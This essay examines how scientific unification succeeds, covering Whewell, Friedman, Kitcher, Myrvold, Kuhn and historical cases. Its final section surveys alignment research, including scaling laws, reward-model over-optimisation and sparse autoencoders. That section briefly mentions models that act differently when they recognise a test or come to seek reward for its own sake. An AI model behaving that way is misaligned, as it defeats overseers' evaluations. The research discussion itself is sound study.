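The vortex atom was not consilient in Whewell's sense. Thomson had chosen vortices because they were permanent, and he guessed at his account of sodium rather than deriving it from the motion of the rings. When physicists worked out definite consequences of the theory, they found conflicts with observation. In the simplest version, an atom's mass grows with the square of its ring's radius. A mercury atom is about 200 times as heavy as a hydrogen atom, so its ring should be √200, or about 14, times as wide. Its volume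 would then be about 14³, or more than 2,700, times as large, which experiments contradicted. Rings should also slow down when they gain energy, so sound should travel slower in a hot gas, but it travels faster.

The Irish physicist George FitzGerald discussed these problems in 1896 and suggested thicker rings or worm-shaped vortices instead. If chlorine had had a different atomic weight, some other vortex could have accounted for that too. Kragh concludes that the theory "explained too much – and therefore too little". Physicists had mostly abandoned it by the end of the 1890s without clearly refuting it.

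Whewell's claim therefore passes this test, and the extra shapes resemble the extra assumptions he criticised in the particle theory of light. But the vortex atom is a good reason not to trust a theory merely because it describes everything in terms of one substance.

### Friedman and Kitcher on explanation

In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974), the philosopher Michael Friedman argued that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we must simply accept. Physicists once had to accept separately that compressing a gas raises its pressure and that light gases diffuse faster than heavy ones. The kinetic theory derives both laws from the motion of molecules.

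This requires a way to count facts. Anyone can join two laws with "and" and call the result one law, so Friedman counted only laws that are independently acceptable. Roughly, two laws are independently acceptable if someone could have enough evidence for one without having enough for the other. The joined law then counts as two, but so does almost any other law. "All metals expand when heated" is equivalent to "copper expands when heated" and "all other metals expand when heated", and an experimenter could have good evidence for the statement about copper alone.

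The philosopher Philip Kitcher showed in 1976 that, on Friedman's definition, a law can explain others only if it cannot be divided like this. That excludes many ordinary explanations, such as those that combine the gas laws with energy conservation. Roche and Sober argue in *Explanation = unification?* that changing the definition would meet Kitcher's objection, but they also offer a new criticism of Friedman's theory.

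Kitcher's own account, from 1981, measures unification by counting patterns of argument instead of facts. A pattern is an outline of a derivation with blanks, plus rules for filling them in. In Mendelian genetics, for example, a geneticist fills in the parents' alleles and which of them are dominant, then calculates the ratio of traits among the offspring. The outline is the same for peas and flies. In Kitcher's view, our beliefs are better unified if we can derive more conclusions from fewer patterns, and if the patterns are stringent, meaning they strictly limit what can go in the blanks.

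An obvious objection is that an empty pattern could count as extremely unifying. "God wants *P* to be true, and whatever God wants is true, so *P* is true" yields every fact from a single pattern. Kitcher discussed this example and answered that the pattern is not stringent, because any sentence can replace *P*. This answer deals with the extreme case, but he gave no exact way to weigh stringency against the number of conclusions. The feedback formula is an intermediate case. Its mathematics is strict, but a cybernetician could apply it to almost anything, so it's hard to tell how highly Kitcher would have to rate cybernetics.

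### Morrison on unifying and explaining

Friedman and Kitcher both treated explanation as a kind of unification. In *Unifying Scientific Theories* (2000), Morrison argued that the two are separate and that a theory can unify phenomena without explaining them. One of her examples is Maxwell's theory, which joined electricity, magnetism and light without settling on a mechanism.

She also distinguished synthetic unification, which describes different phenomena in one framework, from reductive unification, which shows that they are the same kind of thing. Electric and magnetic fields remain distinct quantities in Maxwell's equations. Physicists did not understand that the division between them depends on the observer's motion until Einstein's work in 1905.

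Muller (2001), in *Critical Discussion of Unifying Scientific Theories*, replies that Morrison and Friedman mean different things by "explanation". Morrison seems to require a mechanical explanation, but she never defines the term, and Friedman had no such requirement. Muller also thinks it is trivial that unification alone does not get a theory accepted. Physicists had proposed unified theories based on supersymmetry decades earlier but accepted none of them, because there was no independent evidence. Unification might still decide between two theories that are otherwise equally good.

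Morrison found so many kinds of unity in her cases that she thought a general theory of unification was impossible. Muller calls this premature and sketches a definition for physics. Under this definition, a theory unifies two others if it covers both and has fewer free parameters (numbers that experimenters must supply) than the two have together. Maxwell's theory qualifies because it makes the speed of light and the ratio of the two units of charge a single number.

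Morrison's distinction between unifying and explaining seems right, whatever we conclude about Maxwell. The periodic table connected the properties of the elements for decades before physicists could explain why. Fisher and Wright shared most of their mathematics but disagreed about how important chance was in evolution.

### Myrvold's measure

Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, avoids the question of explanation by measuring how much a hypothesis makes one fact informative about another. The information that fact *p* gives about fact *q*, in bits, is

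*I*(*p*, *q*) = log₂ [Pr(*q* given *p*) / Pr(*q*)].

This is zero if the facts are independent. The degree to which a hypothesis *h* unifies them is the increase in information when we assume *h*:

*U* = *I*(*p*, *q* given *h*) − *I*(*p*, *q*).

Suppose that *p* and *q* are independent and each has a probability of 0.5. If *h* is true, each still has a probability of 0.5 on its own, but the probability of *q* given *p* rises to 0.9. Then

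*U* = log₂ (0.9/0.5) = log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85 bits.

Myrvold then asks whether unification is evidence. If we measure the support that evidence *e* gives *h* by log₂ [Pr(*h* given *e*) / Pr(*h*)], it follows from the rules of probability that

support from *p* and *q* together = support from *p* + support from *q* + *U*.

In the example, neither fact supports *h* on its own, so all the support comes from *U*. Without assuming *h*, the probability that both facts hold is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If *h* is true, it is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which is 1.8 times as high. Learning both facts would therefore raise the probability of *h* from, say, 10% to 18%. This argument does not assume that nature is simple.

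One of Myrvold's real examples is the motion of Mars, which takes 1.88 years to go round the sky but sometimes appears to move backwards. In a basic Earth-centred system, an astronomer can freely choose the interval between these reversals. In Copernicus's system, a reversal happens when the Earth overtakes Mars. The Earth completes one orbit a year and Mars completes 1/1.88, or 0.532, so the Earth gains 0.468 of an orbit a year and overtakes Mars every 1/0.468 = 2.14 years, which is the interval astronomers observe.

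Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer whose Earth-centred system Copernicus challenged, got the right interval by adding a rule that tied the planets' motions to the Sun's. With this rule, the two numbers are just as informative about each other in his system. But there was no reason to expect the rule in advance, so Myrvold argues that this version should have a lower initial probability than Earth-centred systems in general.

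The measure is useful only while some of a theory's numbers have not yet been fixed. Once an astronomer has put the 1.88 years into Copernicus's system, the theory already implies the 2.14 years, so learning one number no longer changes the probability of the other.

### Lange's objection

In 2004 the philosopher Marc Lange objected that this measure leaves out what matters most, whether a theory gives the facts a common explanation. Einstein proposed in 1905 that light comes in packets, or quanta. On a rival hypothesis, there are no quanta, but by coincidence light always behaves as if there were. Both hypotheses make the phenomena equally informative about one another, but Lange thought the evidence supported Einstein's more.

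Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, replies with an example about coins. Suppose two reports of ten coin tosses are identical. They may describe a single series of tosses or two separate ones. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, so the match raises the probability of a single series relative to two separate ones by a factor of 1,024. It gives the same boost to the hypothesis that two separate series happened to match, but that hypothesis began with only 1/1,024 of the probability of two separate series, so the boost only makes up for its low starting probability. In the same way, the evidence supports the coincidence about light as much as it supports quanta, but the coincidence was far less probable to begin with.

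Lange also used a medical example, which *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification* (Blanchard, 2018) adapts. A patient has a facial rash and pleuritis, an inflammation around the lungs. Lupus can cause both, but the patient might instead have flu, which can cause the pleuritis, and an unrelated disease that causes the rash. Once we assume lupus, one symptom gives no further information about the other, so Myrvold's measure does not favour lupus over the two diseases.

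Myrvold answers that we should compare how common the diseases are. If each affects 1 person in 1,000 independently, only 1 in a million has both flu and the other disease, so lupus is 1,000 times more probable before we consider the symptoms. If lupus were rarer than the combination, a doctor should prefer the two-disease explanation. Blanchard thinks it still matters that one disease can explain both symptoms. If lupus explains the rash, it can explain the pleuritis too, whereas the two separate explanations do not support each other, and this difference affects the initial probabilities.

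Myrvold's reply seems right about how much the evidence adds. But it also means that his measure alone cannot distinguish a common cause from a coincidence, which is a limitation if we want to know why a unification works. In *Unification and Surprise*, Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid raise a different problem, arguing that Myrvold defines evidence too narrowly and should include observations outside a theory's intended subject.

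### The case against expecting unity

Some philosophers doubt that the world is unified enough to justify the search for general theories. In *The Dappled World* (1999), Nancy Cartwright argued that the laws of physics are well supported mainly in settings where little interferes, such as laboratory apparatus or the solar system. Nobody can use Newton's laws to predict where a banknote will land when the wind blows it across a city square, and Cartwright thought we had no good reason to assume that those laws completely govern its motion. But the laws could hold for the banknote even if the calculation is too difficult, and engineers can calculate the force of the wind on simpler objects.

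John Dupré argued in *The Disorder of Things* (1993) that living things have no single correct classification. Botanists traditionally put onions and garlic in the lily family, while cooks classify them differently, and neither is wrong. Biologists also have trouble defining species, since Mayr's definition depends on interbreeding and so does not suit organisms that reproduce without mating.

These are good reasons not to expect one theory of everything, but they do not rule out connections between particular fields. *Interfield Theories* (Darden and Maull, 1977) defends this middle position. A field has its own problems, facts and techniques, and an interfield theory identifies a relation between the things that two fields study, such as cause to effect or part to whole. The paper's main example is the theory that genes are parts of chromosomes. Geneticists had found that some genes tend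 to be inherited together. If these linked genes are on the same chromosome, there should be as many groups of them as pairs of chromosomes, and the fruit fly has four of each. Geneticists and cell biologists could thus test each other's results while keeping their own methods.

### Which account fits cybernetics

Myrvold's account best separates cybernetics from the successful cases, and his analysis of Newton's theory shows why. Suppose the Sun attracts every planet with a force proportional to *r*^λ, where *r* is the distance and λ is the same for all planets. Newton showed that if a nearly circular orbit keeps the same orientation, λ must be −2, and Kepler's rule follows from that value. We can therefore use the orientation of one planet's orbit to predict how the orbital periods of all the others are related. But if each planet had its own value of λ, the equations would look the same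 and we would learn little or nothing about one planet by measuring another.

Cybernetics was in this second position because the values in the feedback formula differed from system to system. This makes the criticism that cyberneticians shared a vocabulary but not a law more exact. Quarks, by contrast, had the same charges in families of hadrons and in scattering experiments.

The other accounts make the contrast harder to see. Friedman could say that a single principle of feedback replaced many separate facts, and Kitcher could say that a single pattern of argument applied to many systems. Whewell's consilience gives nearly the same result as Myrvold's measure, but it doesn't come in degrees and depends on which facts the theorist had in mind. Darden and Maull help explain where the shared quantities come from. Geneticists and cell biologists were studying the same chromosomes, but an amplifier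 and the pupil of an eye share no parts.

Nobody can calculate *U* exactly for most of these cases, because the probabilities are matters of judgement. *U* also depends on which facts we compare. Stark could use some facts about the pupil reflex to predict others, so feedback theory did unify facts about the eye. *U* is probably also slightly positive for Wiener's comparison of tremor with a badly steered ship, which gave him some reason to expect such a disorder.

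## What the historical cases share and where they differ

We can compare the cases one ingredient at a time, though nobody can calculate exactly how much each theory unified. In the table, "usable data" means numbers from which someone could in principle have found the relation.

| Case | Regularity | Instrument | Agreed measurement | Bridging concept | Years from usable data to unification | Years from unification to explanation |
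|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements | steps in atomic weight within families | balance, spectroscope | Cannizzaro's atomic weights | atomic number, found later | 9 or 26 | 44 |
| Stars | redder dwarfs are fainter | prism and photographic plate | Harvard classes, parallaxes | ionisation, found later | 9 | 6 for the classes, 24 for the giants |
| Hadrons | rule linking charge and strangeness | accelerator, bubble chamber | shared particle tables | quarks, found later | 4 | 3 (13 to general acceptance) |
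| Energy | fixed ratio of work to heat | sensitive thermometer | units of work and heat | work | at least 10 | 5 |
| Electricity, magnetism and light | ratio of units of charge near the speed of light | torsion balance, galvanometer | absolute units | field | 5 | 0 |
| Heredity and selection | Mendel's ratios, correlations between relatives | none new | counts and body measurements | gene | 18 | 0 |
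| Electrical units | Ohm's law | spinning coil | the ohm | absolute units | 33 | not a theory |
| Cybernetics | none shared between fields | none shared | bits, loop gain | feedback | never | never |

The intervals depend on judgement. Chemists had usable atomic weights either in 1843, with Gmelin's list, or in 1860, after Karlsruhe. Mendeleev published his table in 1869 and Moseley explained its order in 1913. The interval for heredity is 18 years from the rediscovery of Mendel's work to Fisher's 1918 paper, but would be 52 if we started with Mendel. For energy, the starting point is Carnot's unpublished calculation, made by 1832, and the explanation is Helmholtz's derivation of the law from mechanics. Six successes remain after excluding the ohm, which was an agreement about measurement and not a unification.

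In all six cases, scientists had usable data for at least four years before anyone unified them. So a shortage of data was not always the main obstacle, although we can tell which data were usable only because we now know the theory that unified them.

### Testing the four ingredients

Every success involved a quantitative regularity, but the regularity did not always come first. Joule suspected that work and heat were convertible before he found the ratio. Physicists knew the rule for strangeness before they sorted the hadrons into families, but noticed the equal mass steps in the family of ten only afterwards. Cyberneticians also had regularities, such as the behaviour of the pupil, but none that held in more than one field.

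New instruments were essential for stars and hadrons, because nobody could have classified 225,300 spectra by eye or seen an omega-minus without a detector. They were much less important in the other cases. Fisher used measurements of families that others had already collected, and Weber and Kohlrausch used fairly ordinary electrical equipment. A lack of instruments didn't cause cybernetics to fail either, since Stark could measure the pupil's feedback loop well enough to predict how fast it would oscillate.

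Every success had agreed measurements, at least in the sense that one person could convert another's figures. Formal agreement, through a congress, a committee or an official list, was important only for the elements, the stars and the hadrons, where scientists had to combine hundreds or thousands of figures from many laboratories. Maxwell could use the ratio of the units of charge, which two careful experimenters had measured, before anyone had issued a standard ohm. The need for formal agreement seems to depend on how many people's numbers a theory must combine. Agreed measurements are not sufficient, because cybernetics had a well-defined unit of information, the bit, and still did not succeed.

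None of the three classifications began with a bridging concept. Mendeleev worked without atomic number, Russell without ionisation and Gell-Mann, in 1961, without quarks. In the other three successes, the bridging concept arrived at about the same time as the unification and is hard to separate from it. For example, saying that Maxwell needed the field is close to saying that he needed his theory. Cybernetics had a bridging concept, feedback, which led to at least one testable prediction about tremor, but this was not enough for it to succeed.

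Unlike cybernetics, each of the six successes had some quantity that kept the same value, or followed the same rule, across different kinds of evidence. But this feature stands out because of the comparison with cybernetics, so cybernetics cannot also serve as a test of it.

### Three routes to unification

The chemists, astronomers and particle physicists found an order first and an explanation later. This approach requires many comparable items and a property that different observers can measure consistently. The property need not be the fundamental one. Atomic weight was only a rough substitute for atomic number, but it was good enough for ordering the elements. The classification must also be complete enough that a gap suggests an undiscovered member. It helps if the classes do not depend on a theory, because the theory may be wrong. Astronomers kept the Harvard classes when they gave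 up Russell's theory of how stars age.

In these cases, the explanation came largely from other areas of research. Moseley used X-rays, Saha borrowed a formula from chemistry, and the best evidence for quarks came from scattering electrons and neutrinos. Researchers who follow this route may therefore have to wait for advances in another field.

Unification worked differently for energy and light, where a measured constant linked two fields. Linking fields this way requires two independent methods of measuring the same quantity, errors small enough to reveal a disagreement, and a reason to compare the results. The match need not be very precise, and a rough one could impress Maxwell because it was unlikely to occur by chance. Suppose the ratio of the units of charge could have been anything from 1 to 1,000,000 km/s, with every factor of ten equally likely. The chance that it would fall within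 5% of the speed of light is then log₁₀(1.05/0.95)/6, or about 0.7%.

By the same calculation, someone who compared 100 unrelated pairs of constants would have about an even chance of finding at least one match that good by coincidence, and a higher chance if they allowed factors such as √2. Weber's theory did involve √2, but Kirchhoff and Weber had derived it, which is much better than choosing it to improve the match.

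Fisher showed mathematically that the results of two rival camps were compatible. This approach requires each camp to have results that the other cannot simply dismiss, and the supposed conflict must depend on a calculation that someone can check. Pearson's calculation of how similar relatives should be was a better objection than a general complaint about Mendelism, because Yule could find the assumption that caused the problem. The approach may need no new data, but it does need people willing to take both sides' results seriously. Only one of the cases followed it, so these requirements are little more than a description of what happened there.

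### Kuhn on measurement and theory

Thomas Kuhn argued in a 1961 paper, *The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science*, that physicists seldom discover laws by examining measurements unless they already have a theory to guide their search. Andrich (1998), in *Theory precedes measurement*, quotes Kuhn's remark that the road from law to measurement "can rarely be traveled in the reverse direction".

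Kuhn started with textbook tables that list predicted numbers beside measured ones. *The Pendulum as a Social Institution* (Bloor, 2016) reproduces his example, in which a theory gives 1.414 and an experiment gives 1.418. The difference is about 0.3%, but a student can't tell from the numbers alone whether that is good. *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'* (Bokulich and Bocchi) reports Kuhn's observation that spectroscopists expected the first six or eight digits to agree, while theorists of stellar magnitudes were often satisfied with agreement within a factor of ten. He concluded that students learn from the tables what their profession counts as "reasonable agreement".

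The "fifth law" is a joke among experimenters that no experiment gives quite the expected result. A real pendulum, for instance, has a bob of finite size and moves through air. Physicists correct for such effects, and Kuhn argued that they judge their instruments and techniques partly by whether the results agree with existing theory. Without a theory, they would not know which discrepancies to remove. Measurement matters most when a discrepancy remains after every attempt to remove it. Astronomers found Neptune because Uranus did not follow the orbit they had calculated from Newton's theory.

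Experimenters can also use a theory to decide what apparatus to build. In *The Route to Normal Science* and the chapter that follows it, Kuhn notes that people who measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances found no simple law. Coulomb succeeded with special apparatus for measuring the force between point charges, which he designed because he already thought particles of electricity acted on each other at a distance. Similarly, Bloor recounts Kuhn's claim that chemists' measurements of combining weights were inconsistent until Dalton's atomic theory gave them a reason to refine their methods in a particular direction.

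The cases partly support Kuhn's argument. Joule's search for a constant and the mass of the omega-minus fit it well. Weber and Kohlrausch also had a theory when they made their measurement, but it was Weber's, and their number became the best evidence for Maxwell's. So a theory can lead to a useful measurement that ends up supporting a different theory.

The work on stars is harder to reconcile with Kuhn's argument, because Hertzsprung and Russell found the relation between spectral class and luminosity without a theory that predicted it. Mendeleev likewise did not know why the properties of elements recur with atomic weight. Kuhn could reply that he was writing about physics and that he said "rarely", but then his argument applies to fewer of the cases.

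Whether the historical cases required a prior theory depends on what counts as one. All of them required theory about the measurements, but only some required a theory of the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes an instrument's reading from a measurement result, which is a claim about the object. Getting from the reading to the result requires a model of the measuring process. A surveyor, for example, must correct a length for the expansion of the measuring rod. Similarly, Russell had to know how distance affects brightness before he could calculate luminosities, but he did not need a theory of stars.

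Biology has another counterexample. In *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved*, Burian describes how Jean Brachet, a Belgian embryologist, began in 1927 to trace where DNA and RNA occur in embryos. Most biologists then thought that RNA belonged to plants and DNA to animals. Brachet used an enzyme that attacks only RNA to stain the two separately, and he estimated the amount of each. He first guessed that RNA was the raw material for DNA, because one fell as the other rose. By 1952 he had strong evidence that most RNA is outside the nucleus and that cells need plenty of it to make protein. He had very little theory to guide him, but his main results were about where substances are and what they do, so his work is a better example of discovery through measurement than of a quantitative law found that way.

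If Kuhn is right that experimenters adjust their methods until the numbers fit, the fit is weaker evidence for the theory. He compared the history of combining weights to a self-fulfilling prophecy. Brauner's low value for tellurium, which matched Mendeleev's mistaken prediction, may be an example of such adjustment. Rowland's correction to the ohm is a counterexample, because it moved Maxwell's result further from the speed of light and Rowland published it anyway.

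Even the relation between electricity and light later became part of how physicists measured. Bokulich and Bocchi describe how Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley, tried in the 1920s to settle on one set of values for the constants of nature, because physicists were using many inconsistent ones. He compared three values for the speed of light:

| Method | Speed (km/s) |
|---|---|
| Rotating mirror (Michelson) | 299,796 ± 4 |
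| Electric waves along a wire (Mercier) | 299,700 ± 30 |
| Ratio of the units of charge (Rosa and Dorsey), as reported | 299,710 ± 30 |
| The same ratio, with Birge's corrections | 299,790 ± 10 |

Birge assumed Maxwell's theory and used the ratio of electrostatic to electromagnetic units, which had once been evidence for that theory, as another measurement of the speed of light. Physicists standardised the constants using theories that those constants had once helped test, so the order in which results appear in a mature science is a poor guide to the order in which they were discovered.

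### The problem of selected cases

The six successes were chosen for the table because they succeeded, so the features they share may not explain their success. Suppose that 100 fields attempt a unification, 10 succeed, and 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures have a quantitative regularity. Then 9 of the 10 successes have one, but so do 81 of the 90 failures, and a field has a 10% chance of success with or without one. A historian who read only about the successes could not tell that the regularity made no difference.

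Six cases would be a small sample even if someone had chosen them at random. If only 61% of successful unifications had a given feature, all six cases in a random sample would still have it about 5% of the time.

*The Dilemma of Case Studies* (Pitt, 2001) raises a more general problem with arguing from historical cases. If philosophers choose a case because it illustrates their claim, they may have distorted the history to fit. If they start with the case, they cannot reasonably generalise from one, two or three examples. Pitt concludes that case studies are "at best heuristics". He also warns that the meanings of basic terms change. We say that Galileo observed Jupiter's moons through his telescope, and we also call a space probe's picture of the moon Io an observation, though it reaches us through a long chain of computers and transmitters. The word "instrument" in the table has the same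 weakness. It covers both a chemist's balance and a 72-inch bubble chamber, and under a loose enough definition every science has always had instruments.

Burian replies that this is a false dilemma. Historians can follow one problem over a long period, or compare how different groups approached it, without claiming to have found a rule for all science. A good set of cases can still reveal ways of working that philosophers had overlooked. This answers Pitt's objection when the conclusions are modest, but the sample is still small.

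Familiar stories also need checking. Bolinska and Martin (2021), in *The tragedy of the canon*, argue that philosophers assembled their stock of examples rather haphazardly. One favourite concerns Augustin-Jean Fresnel's wave theory of light, which implied that the shadow of a disc should have a bright spot at its centre. The spot was there, but finding it did not immediately win the argument, contrary to the usual story. The committee that gave Fresnel a prize was more impressed by his account of a known effect, diffraction at a straight edge, and its supporters of the particle theory did not change their minds, at least for some time.

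Bolinska and Martin propose that a case is evidence about a factor only if the outcome depended on it. We can sometimes check whether it did. Leal and colleagues used Gmelin's atomic weights and still recovered most of the similarities among the elements. Hertzsprung identified giant stars without reliable parallaxes. In both cases, a factor that looks indispensable in hindsight had at least a partial substitute.

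### How far the generalisations hold

Cybernetics is a weak control because it differed from the successes in so many ways, including subject, size and ambition. Rival theories within a single case make better controls. Supporters of the bootstrap and of quarks had the same accelerators, particle tables and families of hadrons. Weber and Maxwell had the same value for the ratio of the units of charge. Regularities, instruments and agreed measurements therefore cannot be enough for a successful unification, because the less successful side had them too.

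The negative conclusions are the safest, because one good counterexample can refute a claim that something is always necessary or always sufficient. Fisher's work is good evidence that a unification does not always need a new instrument, and Joule's work is good evidence that the regularity does not always have to be known first. These conclusions do not depend on a representative sample, but they could still be wrong if historians have misunderstood the episodes.

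The positive conclusions are much less secure. The claim that scientists usually need some quantity that connects different kinds of evidence is plausible, but it rests on six hand-picked successes and a few failures. Five of the six come from physics, chemistry and astronomy, where one hydrogen atom is much like another and a constant should have the same value wherever it is measured. The evolutionary synthesis is the only one whose subjects vary as much as people do, and even the correlations between relatives can differ from one population to another.

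## Alignment research: does it have quantitative regularities and instruments?

Researchers have found stable numerical relations in how neural networks learn, but few are directly about alignment. A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. A language model's loss is essentially how badly it predicts the next piece of text.

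### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as developers use larger networks, more data or more computing power. It is usually a power law. For a network with *N* weights,

loss = *a*/*N*^*b*,

where experiments supply the constants *a* and *b*. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that networks with 1 million, 10 million and 100 million weights have losses of 5.00, 3.97 and 3.15. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by about 0.794, which is 1/10^0.1, so *b* is 0.1. A network with a billion weights should then have a loss of about 2.5. Halving the loss would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many weights.

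Developers can therefore estimate how well a large network will perform from experiments on small ones. But scaling laws are still unexplained, as Kepler's rule was before Newton. Nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines *b*. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists several proposed explanations, most of which appeal to patterns in the data, but acknowledges that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings.

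### The edge of stability

Another regularity concerns gradient descent, the standard training method. At each step, it moves the weights downhill on the loss by an amount equal to the slope times a number η, the learning rate. Suppose that along one direction the loss is ½*sw*², where *w* is the distance from the minimum and *s* is the curvature. The slope is *sw*, so one step changes *w* to

*w* − η*sw* = (1 − η*s*)*w*.

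If η is 0.01 and *s* is 150, each step multiplies *w* by −0.5, so the network overshoots the minimum but ends up closer to it. If *s* is 210, each step multiplies *w* by −1.1, and the network moves further away with each step. The boundary is at *s* = 2/η, which is 200 here. Wiener's account of tremor has the same boundary, since a hand swings wider if each correction is more than twice the error.

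A real network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and its sharpness is the curvature in the most curved one. In experiments on three kinds of network, sharpness rose during training until it reached about 2/η and then stayed near that value. Theorists can explain the plateau quantitatively. Because a real loss is not a perfect parabola, the swings push the weights towards flatter regions. Theorists have no comparable explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks. The result is cleanest when every step uses the whole dataset, but developers normally use small random batches.

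### The case for a theory of deep learning

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of neural network training is emerging, which they call "learning mechanics". They offer five lines of evidence:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Networks without nonlinear steps, for example, learn the strongest patterns in the data first, and realistic networks often learn simple patterns first too.
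- Very large networks become simpler in the limit. An infinitely wide network either hardly changes its internal representations during training or reorganises them, depending on how its designers scale its output. Finite networks show a similar contrast.
- Simple empirical laws, such as the two above, describe some overall properties of training.
- Theorists have worked out how some training settings should change with size, so developers can choose a learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one.
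- Different networks often behave alike. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

They also argue that nothing about the learning process is hidden. Researchers know the exact rule that changes the weights and can record every weight at every step. The difficulty is that billions of weights interact with one another and with data that nobody can characterise simply.

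Astronomers never had such access to stars, but that access may help less than expected. In the historical cases, scientists often had the data they needed for years but lacked a reason to compare particular numbers.

Some critics object that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that successful deep learning is recent, that many more people now study it, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. Others object that theorists understand only networks far simpler than a modern language model. Simon and colleagues respond that partial theories are already useful, for example in choosing learning rates. They agree with other critics that the field needs a theory of data, but think it also needs a theory of how networks learn from data.

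Another objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues think that human experts will stay involved for some time, and that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow. The first claim is a forecast about AI progress and could soon be outdated, but the second does not depend on who discovers the theory.

The objection most relevant to alignment is that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters. Simon and colleagues agree that it matters, and divide the study of networks into physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics is the physics, interpretability is the biology, and a model's goals and personality belong to psychology, which is furthest from their theory.

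So a law that describes a language model's prediction error does not describe its goals or honesty. The model can even reduce its loss by getting better at predicting people's lies and mistakes.

### Over-optimisation of reward models

The best-studied regularity in alignment comes from training models on human preferences. Asking people to judge every answer would be expensive, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model to get high scores from the reward model. Because the reward model is imperfect, raising the score past a certain point can make the answers worse, an effect called over-optimisation.

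Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by letting a large "gold" reward model take the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked the gold score. To measure how far the optimised model had moved from the original, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models choose their answers in the same way. With *d* = √KL, the gain in gold score was

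- *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one
- *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-*n*, KL is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25, where *d* = α/(2β) = 2.5, KL is 6.25 and *n* is about 1,400. With 60,000 answers, *d* is about 3.16 and the gain falls to 1.16, so choosing from over 40 times as many answers gives a slightly worse result.

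Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The constants also varied smoothly with the size of the proxy. But reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-*n* for the same gain, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning still fitted, with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

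Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a partial explanation. Suppose that the true scores of possible answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of *n* answers then scores about σ√(2 ln *n*) above average. Since KL is roughly ln *n*, the gain grows as √KL, as Gao and colleagues had found for small amounts of optimisation. The amount of preference data sets another limit. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and give no information about the rest, so the gain cannot exceed what one would get by picking the best of about 2*M*. Ignoring constants, the gain therefore grows as

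√(the smaller of KL and ln *M*).

This grows very slowly with *M*. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln *M*), doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion, comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons. It accounted for 97–99% of the variation with noise-free labels, and about 95–96% when noise had changed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, ln *M* fitted about as well as √(ln *M*), so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. The theory explains the rise in true score and its ceiling better than the later fall, because an ideal proxy in the model would never make the answers worse.

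This law has a good record for a young field. It passed an advance test, other researchers recovered much of it with different models, and researchers can partly explain it. However, all three studies used another AI model's judgement as the true score, so they don't show how well the formulas describe human approval. Approval also differs from honesty, since people sometimes prefer a false answer. Neither formula covers whether a model acts differently when it recognises a test or comes to seek reward for its own sake.

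### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Researchers also need ways to observe what happens inside a network. For each piece of text, a layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Reading these numbers one at a time rarely helps because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as when a neuron in an image network may respond to both cars and dogs.

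A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. If **h** is the list of activations, then approximately

**h** = *z*₁**e**₁ + *z*₂**e**₂ + … + **b**,

where each **e** is a direction that stands for one feature, each *z* is how active that feature is, and **b** is a constant. A typical autoencoder might have 16,384 features and allow only 64 of them to be active at a time. Researchers train it to reproduce **h** as accurately as possible. They then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to describe what those texts have in common.

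An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce one particular output. To draw one, researchers typically replace parts of the network with something similar to a sparse autoencoder and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. A feature with an activation of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 contributes 2 to the next feature's input. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might connect a Dallas feature to a Texas feature and the Texas feature to the answer, Austin. Researchers can test this account by suppressing the Texas feature and checking whether the answer changes. But a graph describes only one prompt, and if its features are unstable, the graph probably is too.

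### Whether two autoencoders agree

Regnault judged thermometers by whether those of the same type agreed with each other. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied much the same test to autoencoders. They trained two on the same network with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall, and counted a feature as shared if its direction was within about 45° of its partner's. Two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features, while two trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

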